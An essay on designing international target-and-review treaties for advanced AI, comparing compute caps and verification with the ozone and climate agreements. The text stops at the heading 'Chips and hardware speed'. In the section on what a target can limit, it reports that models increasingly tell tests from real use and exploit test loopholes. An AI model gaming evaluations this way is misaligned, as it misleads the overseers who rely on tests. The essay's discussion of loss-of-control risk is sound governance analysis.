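# Designing international target-and-review regimes for advanced AI risk

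## What a target-and-review regime is

A target-and-review regime is an international agreement in which states accept measurable limits or goals, report their actions, let others check those reports, and revise the limits at set intervals. States already have such agreements for the ozone layer and the climate. Several research groups now propose one for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), because AI development in one state can endanger people in all the others, and no state can remove that danger by restraining only its own companies.

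### Why one state's restraint is not enough

If a government makes its AI companies wait a year before they build anything stronger, so that researchers have time to test what already exists, everyone in the world becomes a little safer. But that country alone loses sales, scientific results and perhaps a military edge, while its rivals get the added safety without giving anything up. Each state does best if the others hold back and it does not, which economists call free riding. If every government reasons this way, none of them slows down, even if they would all prefer that everyone did.

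Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found much the same reasoning in the proposals they reviewed, namely that the harms cross borders and that competition between states makes safety a lower priority. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, told UN News (2026) that no country can deal with the technology alone.

The free-riding argument is a little too simple. A large state would suffer much of any catastrophe itself, so it has some reason to be careful even alone. A government that declines to slow down may also be doing so because it thinks the danger is small, not because it is free riding, and no treaty clause will settle that disagreement about the facts. But even a government fully convinced of the danger can see little point in stopping by itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International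 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, estimate that an American pause would gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years.

### Frontier AI and the risks at issue

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, which can now write software, answer scientific questions and carry out tasks on a computer. What counts as frontier AI changes as the technology does, so anyone who drafts an agreement has to define it with a number or a test. The proposals focus mainly on three dangers.

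The first is loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. On evidence up to December 2025, they judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities this would require but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter of 29 November 2026 in which the British government's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that no known method ensures that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

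The second is help with weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. The third is large cyberattacks. In one competition that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use such tools. How likely the worst cases are remains in dispute, but they matter for the free-rider problem because a pathogen, a piece of malicious software or an AI system that nobody controls would not stay in the country that released it.

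### Why large training runs are a candidate for limits

Developers train these models by passing enormous quantities of text, images and other data through a network and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, whenever it gets something wrong. *Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a 4 followed by 24 zeros. FLOP/s is a different unit, which measures the speed of hardware in operations per second.

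Compute matters to treaty designers because models have so far become more capable, fairly predictably, as developers used more of it. It is also hard to hide, unlike an idea for a better algorithm, which can be sent in an email. According to Bengio and colleagues, a frontier training run occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and by the end of 2025 the computing alone cost about $500 million. Scholefield and colleagues, quoting earlier research, call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", meaning that outsiders can find it, suppliers can withhold it, and inspectors can count it.

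The chips also come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories depend on. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Finding the buildings that house the chips is harder. Using public sources and looking only for large sites, Epoch AI located facilities that hold about 15% of the chips. Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips (a standard AI chip from the American firm Nvidia), but may miss smaller ones.

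Training runs are therefore only a candidate for limits, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less compute. They can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one or spread a run over several sites. Each such gain leaves inspectors looking for something smaller.

### One turn of the cycle

A target-and-review regime follows a fixed order: target, national action, report, check, review, response, revised target. An example with round numbers illustrates each step for Halvia, an invented country with one large AI company.

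Halvia joins an agreement whose *target* is a cap. No party may allow a training run above 10^25 FLOP, and each party must declare every site that holds more than 1,000 AI chips. The parties will review the cap after two years.

The agreement binds Halvia, but a company trains the models, so the next step is *national action*. Halvia's parliament passes a law requiring developers to get a licence for any training run above 10^24 FLOP and data-centre owners to register their chips.

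After a year, Halvia submits its *report*. It declares one data centre with 20,000 chips and three large training runs, the biggest of which used 6 × 10^24 FLOP. By its own figures, Halvia is well within the cap.

Then comes the *check*. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Halvia's inspectors start with arithmetic. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, and a training run in practice gets 40% of that, the data centre works at

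20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s,

or about 7 × 10^23 FLOP a day. Halvia could hit the cap in roughly two weeks. Over a whole year the site could do 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 25 times the cap. So a count of the chips cannot clear Halvia, and the inspectors need evidence of what the chips were doing for the rest of the year. (An innocent answer exists: running finished models for customers also takes a great deal of compute.) They also compare the declaration with the chipmakers' sales records, and here they find a gap. The makers shipped 24,000 chips to Halvia. The declared site draws some 20 megawatts and shows up plainly from orbit, while the missing 4,000 chips would draw about 4 and might not.

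At the *review* the parties consider two separate matters. The first is Halvia's behaviour. The chips turn up in a rented hall whose owner never registered them, and the logs show they were used for customer service, not training, so Halvia failed to declare a site but did not break the cap. The second is whether the cap is still tight enough. Bengio and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year, though the data are consistent with anything from two to six. At a factor of three, a run at the cap after two years produces what would have taken 9 × 10^25 FLOP at the start, so the cap would be nine times looser in effect even if every party complied.

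The *response* to Halvia is mild because the breach was minor. Halvia gets six months to fix its register, some technical help, and more frequent inspections. If the logs had shown a secret training run, the parties would have chosen a harsher response, such as stopping chip deliveries.

The last element is the *revised target*. To hold abilities at their starting level, the parties would have to cut the cap to about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Two years looks like too long an interval for a technology moving this fast. Among the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, one has the parties meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold, and another would revise it as often as every couple of months.

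Revision can also loosen limits. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when a compute cap should rise and envisages gradual increases, each made once the parties have met a condition. One possible condition is approval by an expert council that judges whether safety research has advanced far enough. Finke recommends a fixed first period during which a new organisation works out the conditions. Finke found little to copy, because none of the treaties surveyed, which ranged from arms control to ozone, spelled out the circumstances in which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole agreement would end.

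### What a target can limit

Halvia's cap limits an *activity*, the amount of computing in a training run. Parties can count it before anything has gone wrong, but it is only a loose proxy for danger. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come increasingly from work after the initial training and from extra computing when a model is used, some or all of which a narrowly drawn training cap would miss.

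A target can instead name the *outcome* people care about, a level of risk. A 2024 opinion piece in TIME suggested that companies should be free to build more general AI if they can show a regulator that their model's risk of loss of control is below, say, 0.002% a year (one in 50,000), which it gave as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. This limit applies to each model, so fifty models exactly at the limit would together carry a risk of about one in 1,000 a year, if their risks were independent. A drafter would need to say whether the limit covers a model, a country or the world. A larger problem is that nobody can yet measure this risk. When the panel released its first report, its other co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, said in a statement published by the UN (2026) that science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A regulator is therefore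 unlikely to get an assurance as precise as 0.002% a year.

The parties can instead commit to *conduct*, meaning actions required of developers, such as testing a model before release, protecting its weights from theft and admitting auditors. These duties don't require anyone to quantify the risk of catastrophe, and outsiders can check whether a company has met them. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI can be verified, reported on and independently audited. But a company can run every required test and still release a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, which makes passing a test weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

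Most serious designs combine targets for activity, conduct and outcomes. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that uses a compute threshold to identify the models that need attention. Developers above the threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management, and a network of government safety institutes could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The activity target determines which developers are audited, the conduct requirements produce evidence, and officials judge that evidence against the outcome target. This seems the right way to combine the three, although officials must still judge a risk that nobody can measure well.

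### Who sets the target, and who accepts it

In some regimes the parties negotiate the targets and write them into the agreement, as in the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. In others, such as the Paris climate agreement, each state sets its own target and only the reporting and review are common to all. This arrangement is called pledge and review. Under a negotiated target, Halvia's cap is the same as its neighbour's or differs for reasons that both accepted. Under pledge and review, Halvia might promise a cap of 10^25 FLOP and its neighbour 10^27, and both could report full success. Self-set pledges are easier to get because no government has to accept a number it dislikes. For the same reason, they do less to limit free riding, because a state can choose to pledge only what it already planned to do.

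*Participation* means that a state joins a regime and stays in it, while *compliance* means that a member does what it promised. A state that never joins breaks no promise, so a regime can have a perfect compliance record and very little effect. The two also conflict, because a stricter cap or more intrusive inspections may keep out the states whose restraint matters most. For AI, there are currently few such states. Finke assumes an agreement among the NATO members and China, with some less capable countries outside it, and still has to plan for an outsider that acquires enough chips to catch up.

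### The position in December 2026

No international agreement in force in December 2026 sets a quantitative limit on AI. The closest thing is the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which triggers extra duties for developers, wherever they are based, who put such models on the EU market, but sets no cap. Soft commitments and talks have multiplied. Governments met in Geneva in July for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The American and Chinese presidents met in September and agreed only to keep talking and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents, as Mills reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (2026). On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI, as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the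 sand* (2026). Burnham wants a "Manchester Compact" from Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), it would call for three commitments on conduct: human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) adds that Britain needs the United States and China on board.

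## Learn from the ozone and climate agreements

Real countries have gone through the same cycle as Halvia under three environmental agreements: the Montreal Protocol (1987) on ozone, and the Kyoto Protocol (1997) and the Paris Agreement (2015) on greenhouse gases. Montreal worked. Kyoto's members met their targets, but global emissions kept rising. Paris has done some good, but much less than its parties said they wanted. The lessons for AI depend on how much of the difference came from the drafting and how much from ozone being an easier problem.

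### Montreal's target and how the parties tightened it

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them up and the freed chlorine destroys ozone. Ozone filters out most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted this destruction in 1974. In 1985 governments agreed on a framework convention that set no limits on CFCs, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol.

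The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) sets targets by capping each country's consumption, which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. It also caps production separately. A government multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by a score for how much ozone that chemical destroys, then adds up the results for each group of chemicals. CFC-11, a foam-blowing gas, scores 1, and halon 1301, a fire-extinguishing gas, scores 10. Within a group, each country can cut whichever chemicals are easiest for it.

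The Montreal Protocol set each rich country's baseline at its 1986 level of CFC use, which nobody could inflate because the year was already over. The baseline for developing countries was their average use from 1995 to 1997, a period still to come, so they had a reason to use more CFCs in those years. The drafters limited the damage by capping that baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person. An AI agreement that based each country's compute allowance on the chips it had in some future year would likewise encourage countries to stockpile chips, on a much larger scale.

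Under the modest first schedule, parties promised to halve their CFCs by the late 1990s. They soon raised the cut to 75% and then to 100%, according to IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026). The current schedule required rich countries to cut to 25% of their 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996.

The parties could move this fast because of the Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause. Expert panels assess the science and the available technology, and any party can then propose a tighter limit. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the annual meeting. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. The new limit binds every party six months after official notice, with no further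 ratification. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), which the parties agreed in London on 29 June 1990, took effect on 7 March 1991. The next round, agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992, bound all parties from 22 September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*.

Although eight to ten months is very quick for a treaty, it is rather slow for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, a compute cap becomes about twice as loose in eight months.

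The clause also covers only chemicals already on the treaty's lists. To add a new one, the parties must amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. In 2016 they adopted the Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the gases that replaced CFCs in many uses and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. States were still joining ten years later, including Madagascar in August 2026. What an AI treaty allows parties to adjust therefore matters a great deal. If they can adjust only a cap on training runs, and the danger moves to computing done after training, they could spend years ratifying the correction.

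### Bringing in poor countries and outsiders

In 1987 the rich countries made most of the world's CFCs, but China and India were about to buy a lot of refrigerators. The Protocol gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person an extra ten years to meet each limit. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' costs of switching away from these chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *Facts and figures on ozone protection* puts total contributions at nearly $5.1 billion by May 2023. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The treaty acknowledges that developing countries' ability to comply depends on this funding. A developing country that cannot comply because the aid fell short can notify the secretariat, and the parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider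 the case.

A total of $5.1 billion over three decades is cheap. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that runs the treaty day to day, the parties agreed in November 2026 on another $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years.

States that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade bans. Parties could not import CFCs from non-parties from 1990, or export CFCs to them from 1993. Further rules covered goods containing CFCs, so a country that made refrigerators for export had a strong reason to join. A non-party that could prove it was obeying the limits could keep trading, which made the bans fairer. The bans were also harder to escape because a party that refused a later amendment counted as a non-party for the chemicals in that amendment, so the pressure to join applied again with each new list. All 198 states and organisations that could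 join have done so.

### Reports, breaches and results under Montreal

Each party to the Montreal Protocol reports its production, imports and exports of controlled substances every year. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) shows that all 198 parties have reported for every year up to 2023, and that only Armenia had not reported for 2024 when the document was published in August. The secretariat also tells each importing country what exporters reported shipping to it, so its government can compare those figures with its own. Exporters named a destination for 99% of their 2024 shipments by weight. Importers do not have to name a source, and they named one for only 72%.

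When a country's figures exceed its limit, the secretariat asks for an explanation and passes the case to an Implementation Committee of ten parties. Its August report lists eight possible breaches left over from 2024. In five of them, the country's corrected figures were within its limits. Mozambique first reported HFC consumption equivalent to 1,184,182 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of 655,255, then revised that to 652,110. Eritrea's new figure was four tonnes under its limit. These revisions show how much the system relies on governments' own reports, though they don't prove bad faith, since small ministries make mistakes.

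When a country does breach the treaty, the other parties mostly respond with help and a timetable. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 phase-out, the parties restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals and donors paid to close its factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000. The parties can also suspend a member's privileges under the treaty, including its right to trade as a member, but they have seldom needed to, perhaps because everyone knows they can.

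The ozone agreement has worked about as well as any treaty. Annual production of the controlled chemicals fell from more than 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 in 2010, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). By November 2026 the phase-out had reached 99.5%. UNEP (2023) also reported that chlorine from these chemicals in the lower atmosphere was falling by about 15 parts per trillion a year. If compliance continues, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over the Antarctic.

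### What Montreal's checks missed

Rich countries had to stop making CFC-11 in 1996 and developing countries in 2010, and they reported that they had. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues, who measure the gas at remote stations around the world, published *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*. They found that since 2012 the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast as before. They calculated that someone was releasing an extra 13,000 tonnes a year, and differences between stations suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

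Two other groups narrowed down the source. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, asked Chinese foam manufacturers what they used, and many admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheap. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used readings from a Korean and a Japanese station, and weather models of where the polluted air had come from, to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was roughly half of the global increase. The Chinese government raided factories, and by 2019 emissions had dropped most of the way back to their earlier level.

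The story is encouraging because the cheating was discovered and stopped, but it is also a little alarming. Detection took about six years, and the treaty's own reporting system contributed nothing. Scientists could locate the source of part of the increase only because two stations happened to be downwind, and nobody has firmly located the rest. At their meeting in November 2026, the parties discussed building more stations in poorly covered regions but failed to agree. Two months earlier, the World Meteorological Organization had warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). The parties at the November meeting also faced an unexplained gap between governments' reported emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and the amount scientists find in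 the air.

A legal exemption may do more harm than the foam factories did. The Protocol does not count chemicals that are entirely used up as *feedstock*, the raw material for other products such as plastics, because the drafters assumed that almost none would escape. Twenty parties used about 2.2 million tonnes this way in 2024, and Reimann et al. (2026) estimate that typically 3.6% leaks, rather than the 0.5% assumed in earlier projections. If that rate applied to all 2.2 million tonnes, roughly 79,000 tonnes would leak each year instead of 11,000. If leaks continue at this rate, the ozone layer will recover about seven years late. The exemption was a small part of the problem in 1987, and it became more important because the parties dealt with the rest. Any exemption in an AI agreement, such as one for computing that is not training, deserves its own review date.

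### Kyoto's negotiated targets and its penalty

Negotiators for the Kyoto Protocol tried the same approach on greenhouse gases. Industrialised countries accepted targets for 2008 to 2012 that averaged about 5% below their 1990 emissions. The European Union agreed to 8% below, Canada and Japan agreed to 6%, and Russia promised only not to exceed its 1990 level. Developing countries, including China, accepted no limits. The United States negotiated a target of 7% below but never ratified the protocol.

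Kyoto turned each target into units, one per tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Suppose Halvia emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a target of 8% below that. It would receive 92 million units for each of the five years, or 460 million in total. At the end, it would have to hold a unit for every tonne it had emitted over the period. It could buy more units from countries with spare ones, or earn them by paying for emissions cuts in developing countries.

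The treaty's Compliance Committee had a ten-member *enforcement branch* that could find that a country had broken the rules. In 2008 the branch suspended Greece from part of the unit trading because Greece's system for counting emissions fell short, and Greece fixed it within months. A country that missed its target faced stiffer consequences. It had to submit a plan, lost the right to sell units, and had its allowance for the next period cut by 1.3 times the excess. If Halvia finished 10 million units short, it would start the next period with 13 million fewer. The extra 30% is equivalent to interest of about 5.4% a year over five years.

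This penalty was easy to avoid because it applied in the next period, and each country had to agree to its own target for that period. A country that expected a deduction could hold out for a looser target, refuse to take one, or leave. In December 2011, with its emissions about 17% above their 1990 level, Canada gave notice that it would leave. Its environment minister said that staying in would cost 14 billion Canadian dollars in purchased units. Withdrawal took a year and cost nothing. Japan and Russia stayed in the treaty but took no targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created the second period came into force on that period's last day, and no country ever incurred the 1.3 penalty.

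*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 countries that participated fully met their targets, nine of them only by using emissions units they had bought or earned. Together, the 36 countries beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Most of that surplus came from Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours, whose industries had collapsed after 1990, before the treaty existed. With the United States and Canada outside the treaty and China under no emissions limit, global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1990 and 2012.

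*Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* (Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr, 2012) compared countries with and without Kyoto targets. It found that a target lowered a country's domestic emissions by about 7% on average. But the country's carbon footprint, which also counts the emissions behind the goods it imports, did not fall, because members bought more of their carbon-heavy goods from abroad. Developers could respond to an AI cap in the same way, by moving training runs to a country outside it.

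### Pledge and review, rejected and revived

Pledge and review, the approach that replaced Kyoto, was older than Kyoto. Japan proposed it in 1991, while governments were drafting the UN climate convention. Environmental groups mocked it as "hedge and retreat", and many governments disliked it because they wanted real limits on the rich countries. The 1992 convention included a loosely worded aim for industrialised countries to bring emissions back to 1990 levels, but neither pledge and review nor real limits. In 1995 the parties decided to negotiate binding numerical targets, which led to Kyoto.

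By 2009 the objection to pledges had weakened considerably. The United States would not accept a treaty that did not limit China's emissions, China would not accept an externally imposed cap, and the two produced about 40% of the world's carbon dioxide. A summit in Copenhagen failed to agree on a successor to Kyoto, but it produced a list to which countries could add their own pledges, and most large emitters did. The Paris Agreement made this system permanent in 2015. Negotiators settled for pledges because nothing else would include both of the largest emitters, not because they had decided that pledges work better than caps. An AI agreement could easily end up relying on pledges for the same reason.

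The Paris Agreement's binding duties concern procedure, and countries are not obliged to achieve what they pledge. Each country must submit a pledge every five years, and each new pledge is expected to go further than the last. Under the *transparency framework*, countries report their emissions and progress every two years, technical experts check the reports, and other countries can ask questions. Every five years, a *global stocktake* examines whether all the pledges together are enough. A compliance committee can take up a country's failure to submit a pledge or a report, but it must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

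The stocktake does not grade individual countries either. The first, which ended in Dubai in 2023, called on all countries to move away from fossil fuels. UNEP's yearly *Emissions Gap Report* is produced outside the treaty and gives sharper figures, since UNEP doesn't need every government's approval to publish unwelcome ones.

### What Paris has delivered

Projected warming has fallen since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. IISD's *New NDCs Narrow Emissions Gap But Gap Remains Large* reports UNEP's 2025 comparison. In 2015, projected warming this century was just under 4°C under existing policies and 3 to 3.5°C under governments' pledges. Ten years later, the figures were just under 3°C and 2.3 to 2.5°C. Changes in method account for some of the difference, but UNEP judged the drop significant.

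It is harder to establish how much of this Paris caused. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary of its latest edition, notes that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts. It also finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. Defenders of Paris can argue that the pledges encouraged the policies that made solar panels cheap, while sceptics can answer that the panels would have become cheap anyway and governments then pledged to buy them. Both are probably partly right, but we can't observe what would have happened without the agreement.

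Emissions are still far too high to meet the 1.5°C goal. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as the year before, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). To return to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest possible overshoot, countries would have to cut emissions by 45% by 2035, but keeping every current pledge would cut them by only 11 to 15%. Those pledges put the world on track for 2.6°C of warming, and present policies for 2.8°C, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reported. The small difference suggests that governments as a whole have promised little more than they are already doing. Climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) similarly wrote that individual countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than where current trends would take them anyway.

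Nearly every country also missed the February 2025 deadline for new pledges. The UN extended it to the end of September, by which time 60 of 193 parties had announced or submitted one, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. About two thirds had done so by UNEP's October 2026 report, and the rest faced no consequences. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a developing country that reports no data risks losing its money from the Fund.

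Countries can leave the Paris Agreement as easily as they can miss its deadlines. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined three months later under a new president, and left again in January 2026. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the second withdrawal would by itself cancel about 0.1°C of the progress in lowering projected warming. No other country changed its trade rules as a result.

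UNEP's latest report also shows how a review can mislead without anyone intending it. UNEP measures the gap between what countries have pledged and what a safe path requires. It now puts the 2035 gap to the 1.5°C path at 16 billion tonnes, even if countries also deliver the pledges they made conditional on foreign aid. On the previous year's path, the same pledges would have left a gap of 25 billion tonnes. UNEP had good grounds to change the path, since the old one assumed that cuts began in 2020, which they did not. But anyone who compared only the headline figures would think countries had found another nine billion tonnes of cuts, when the difference came from the change of path. The reviewers of an AI agreement will have to change their measures even more often, so they should publish each result on both the old measure and the new one.

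### Do treaties work in general?

Three cases are not many, and people who want an AI treaty often cite Montreal. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) provide a broader check by collecting studies of treaties' effects in every policy field. They searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records, as Steven Hoffman explains in an article for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effect. They then pooled the 82 better studies statistically.

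On average the treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except those on trade and finance. In other fields, including the environment and security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that showed potential to improve treaties. Hoffman and colleagues also concluded that successful treaties worked mainly through *socialisation*, meaning that governments come to see certain conduct as normal, rather than through long legal processes.

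This is a serious warning for anyone who wants to copy Paris, but I would not rely on it too heavily. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers study the ones with good data. Countries also choose which treaties to join. States that sign may already differ from those that don't, and they may accept enforcement mostly where they already expect to comply. One result in the review suggests how misleading this can be. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child probably caused a rise in child labour. That may be true, but it seems at least as likely that the rise had another cause in the countries that ratified it.

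"Enforcement" may also cover a wide range of measures. The published plan for a review of this kind, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists legal penalties and fines but also "naming and shaming". Kyoto had formal penalties and an enforcement branch, and they failed on the one occasion when a large emitter was far over its limit. Montreal has rarely punished a member, but it had the threat of a trade ban. The other members could carry out the ban with little harm to themselves, and no country could escape it by leaving, because leaving triggered it. I suspect that having a threat like this matters more than whether a treaty has a chapter headed "enforcement".

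The good record of trade agreements doesn't show that an AI treaty would work, even if the treaty controlled chip exports. Trade agreements open markets, and exporters lobby their governments to keep them open, whereas chipmakers lobby against export controls because they close a market.

### Why Montreal worked, and how much carries over to AI

Explanations of the ozone agreement's success usually begin with the small number of producers. A couple of dozen companies made nearly all CFCs, and one American firm, DuPont, made about a quarter. Advanced AI is similarly concentrated. The supply of advanced chips depends on even fewer companies, and a handful of developers train the most capable models.

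The second explanation, that industry had substitutes, is true, but for many uses they were not ready in 1987. DuPont had said the year before that it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market, and the treaty created one. The companies that lost the old product could then sell the new one. AI offers only a partial equivalent. A hospital that wants help reading scans may do well with a narrow system that stays under any cap. But much of the demand at the frontier is for more general ability than anyone else has, and a weaker model cannot meet it. Militaries also fear falling behind their rivals in AI, as they never did with refrigerants. Better safety methods could in time produce something like a substitute, a powerful model that developers can show to be safe, but nobody can promise one in five years.

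Costs and benefits also favoured action on ozone. Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites an American government estimate from the time that the limits would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, chiefly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. On those numbers, the country that mattered most had hardly any reason to free-ride. Washington and Beijing have no such estimate for AI that both accept. If both came to believe that the risk of losing control of AI was several percent, the benefits of action might exceed the costs by even more than they did for ozone, but they plainly do not agree on that today.

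Trade measures would partly work for AI. Members that control the supply chain could refuse advanced chips to states outside the agreement, which would hurt most countries more than losing CFCs. This could bring in the many states that might otherwise host a runaway training run. It would have little effect on the United States, whose firms design most of the chips, and a decreasing effect on China, which is building its own industry, yet these are the two countries an agreement needs first.

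Montreal had another advantage that accounts of it tend to leave out. CFCs leaked anywhere ended up in the same atmosphere, where scientists could measure the total without any government's permission. That was how they caught the foam factories. A secret training run leaves no comparable global trace for outsiders to measure. The closest substitutes are data on chip sales and electricity use, which come largely from the records of the companies and states that an inspector would be checking.

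## Choose what to limit

The ozone negotiators had an almost ideal thing to limit, since a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage whoever makes it and shows up in the air. Nobody has found a quantity like that for advanced AI, so drafters have to choose among worse ones. Four tests help them choose:

1. Does the quantity track the danger, so that a lower number really means a safer world?
2. Can outsiders observe it without taking the developer's word?
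3. Is it hard to game, meaning hard to lower on paper while carrying on as before?
4. Will it keep its meaning as the technology changes?

Every quantity that a regime could limit has at least one flaw. People ultimately want to limit the probability of catastrophe, but nobody can measure it. Training compute is much easier to measure, but a given amount of it produces more capable models every year.

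### Training compute per model

Most of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, with thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so a government can step in before a dangerous model exists. A compute threshold also covers abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and more capable models probably have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen in existing ones, as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) note in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Compute is also easier to monitor than the number of weights in a model, which tends to rise with training compute anyway, and easier to measure than the quality of training data, for which no standard method exists.

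Critics answer that the link between compute and ability is only a pattern in past results, and two developments have already weakened it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1's scores on competition mathematics kept rising with the amount of computing spent on each answer. A cap on training compute does not cover that computing. The same model could be fairly harmless when it uses little computing per answer and dangerous when it uses a lot.

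The other development is small models that learn from large ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model. One of them, with about a hundredth as many weights as R1, solved 55.5% of the problems in a hard school mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of the previous year. Skill at competition mathematics doesn't imply skill at weapons design, and small models know fewer facts than large ones. Still, a threshold that covered GPT-4o but not the small model would have limited the weaker of the two, at least in mathematics.

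Defenders of compute limits can reply that someone had to train R1 before the small model could learn from it, so a cap on large training runs also holds back the copies. They can add that long reasoning also needs chips, and many of them if many people use it. Both replies are right, but a cap no longer holds back copies of a large model once its developer has published the weights, as DeepSeek did with R1.

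Compute is also harder for outsiders to verify than is often assumed. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) finds that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that no government has an independent technical way to check them. A company can also stay under a threshold by splitting a run across providers or by building on an existing model. Compute is therefore a good enough measure for choosing which companies to inspect, but too crude for setting their obligations. Scholefield and colleagues likewise describe it as an "initial filter".

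### Chips and hardware speed

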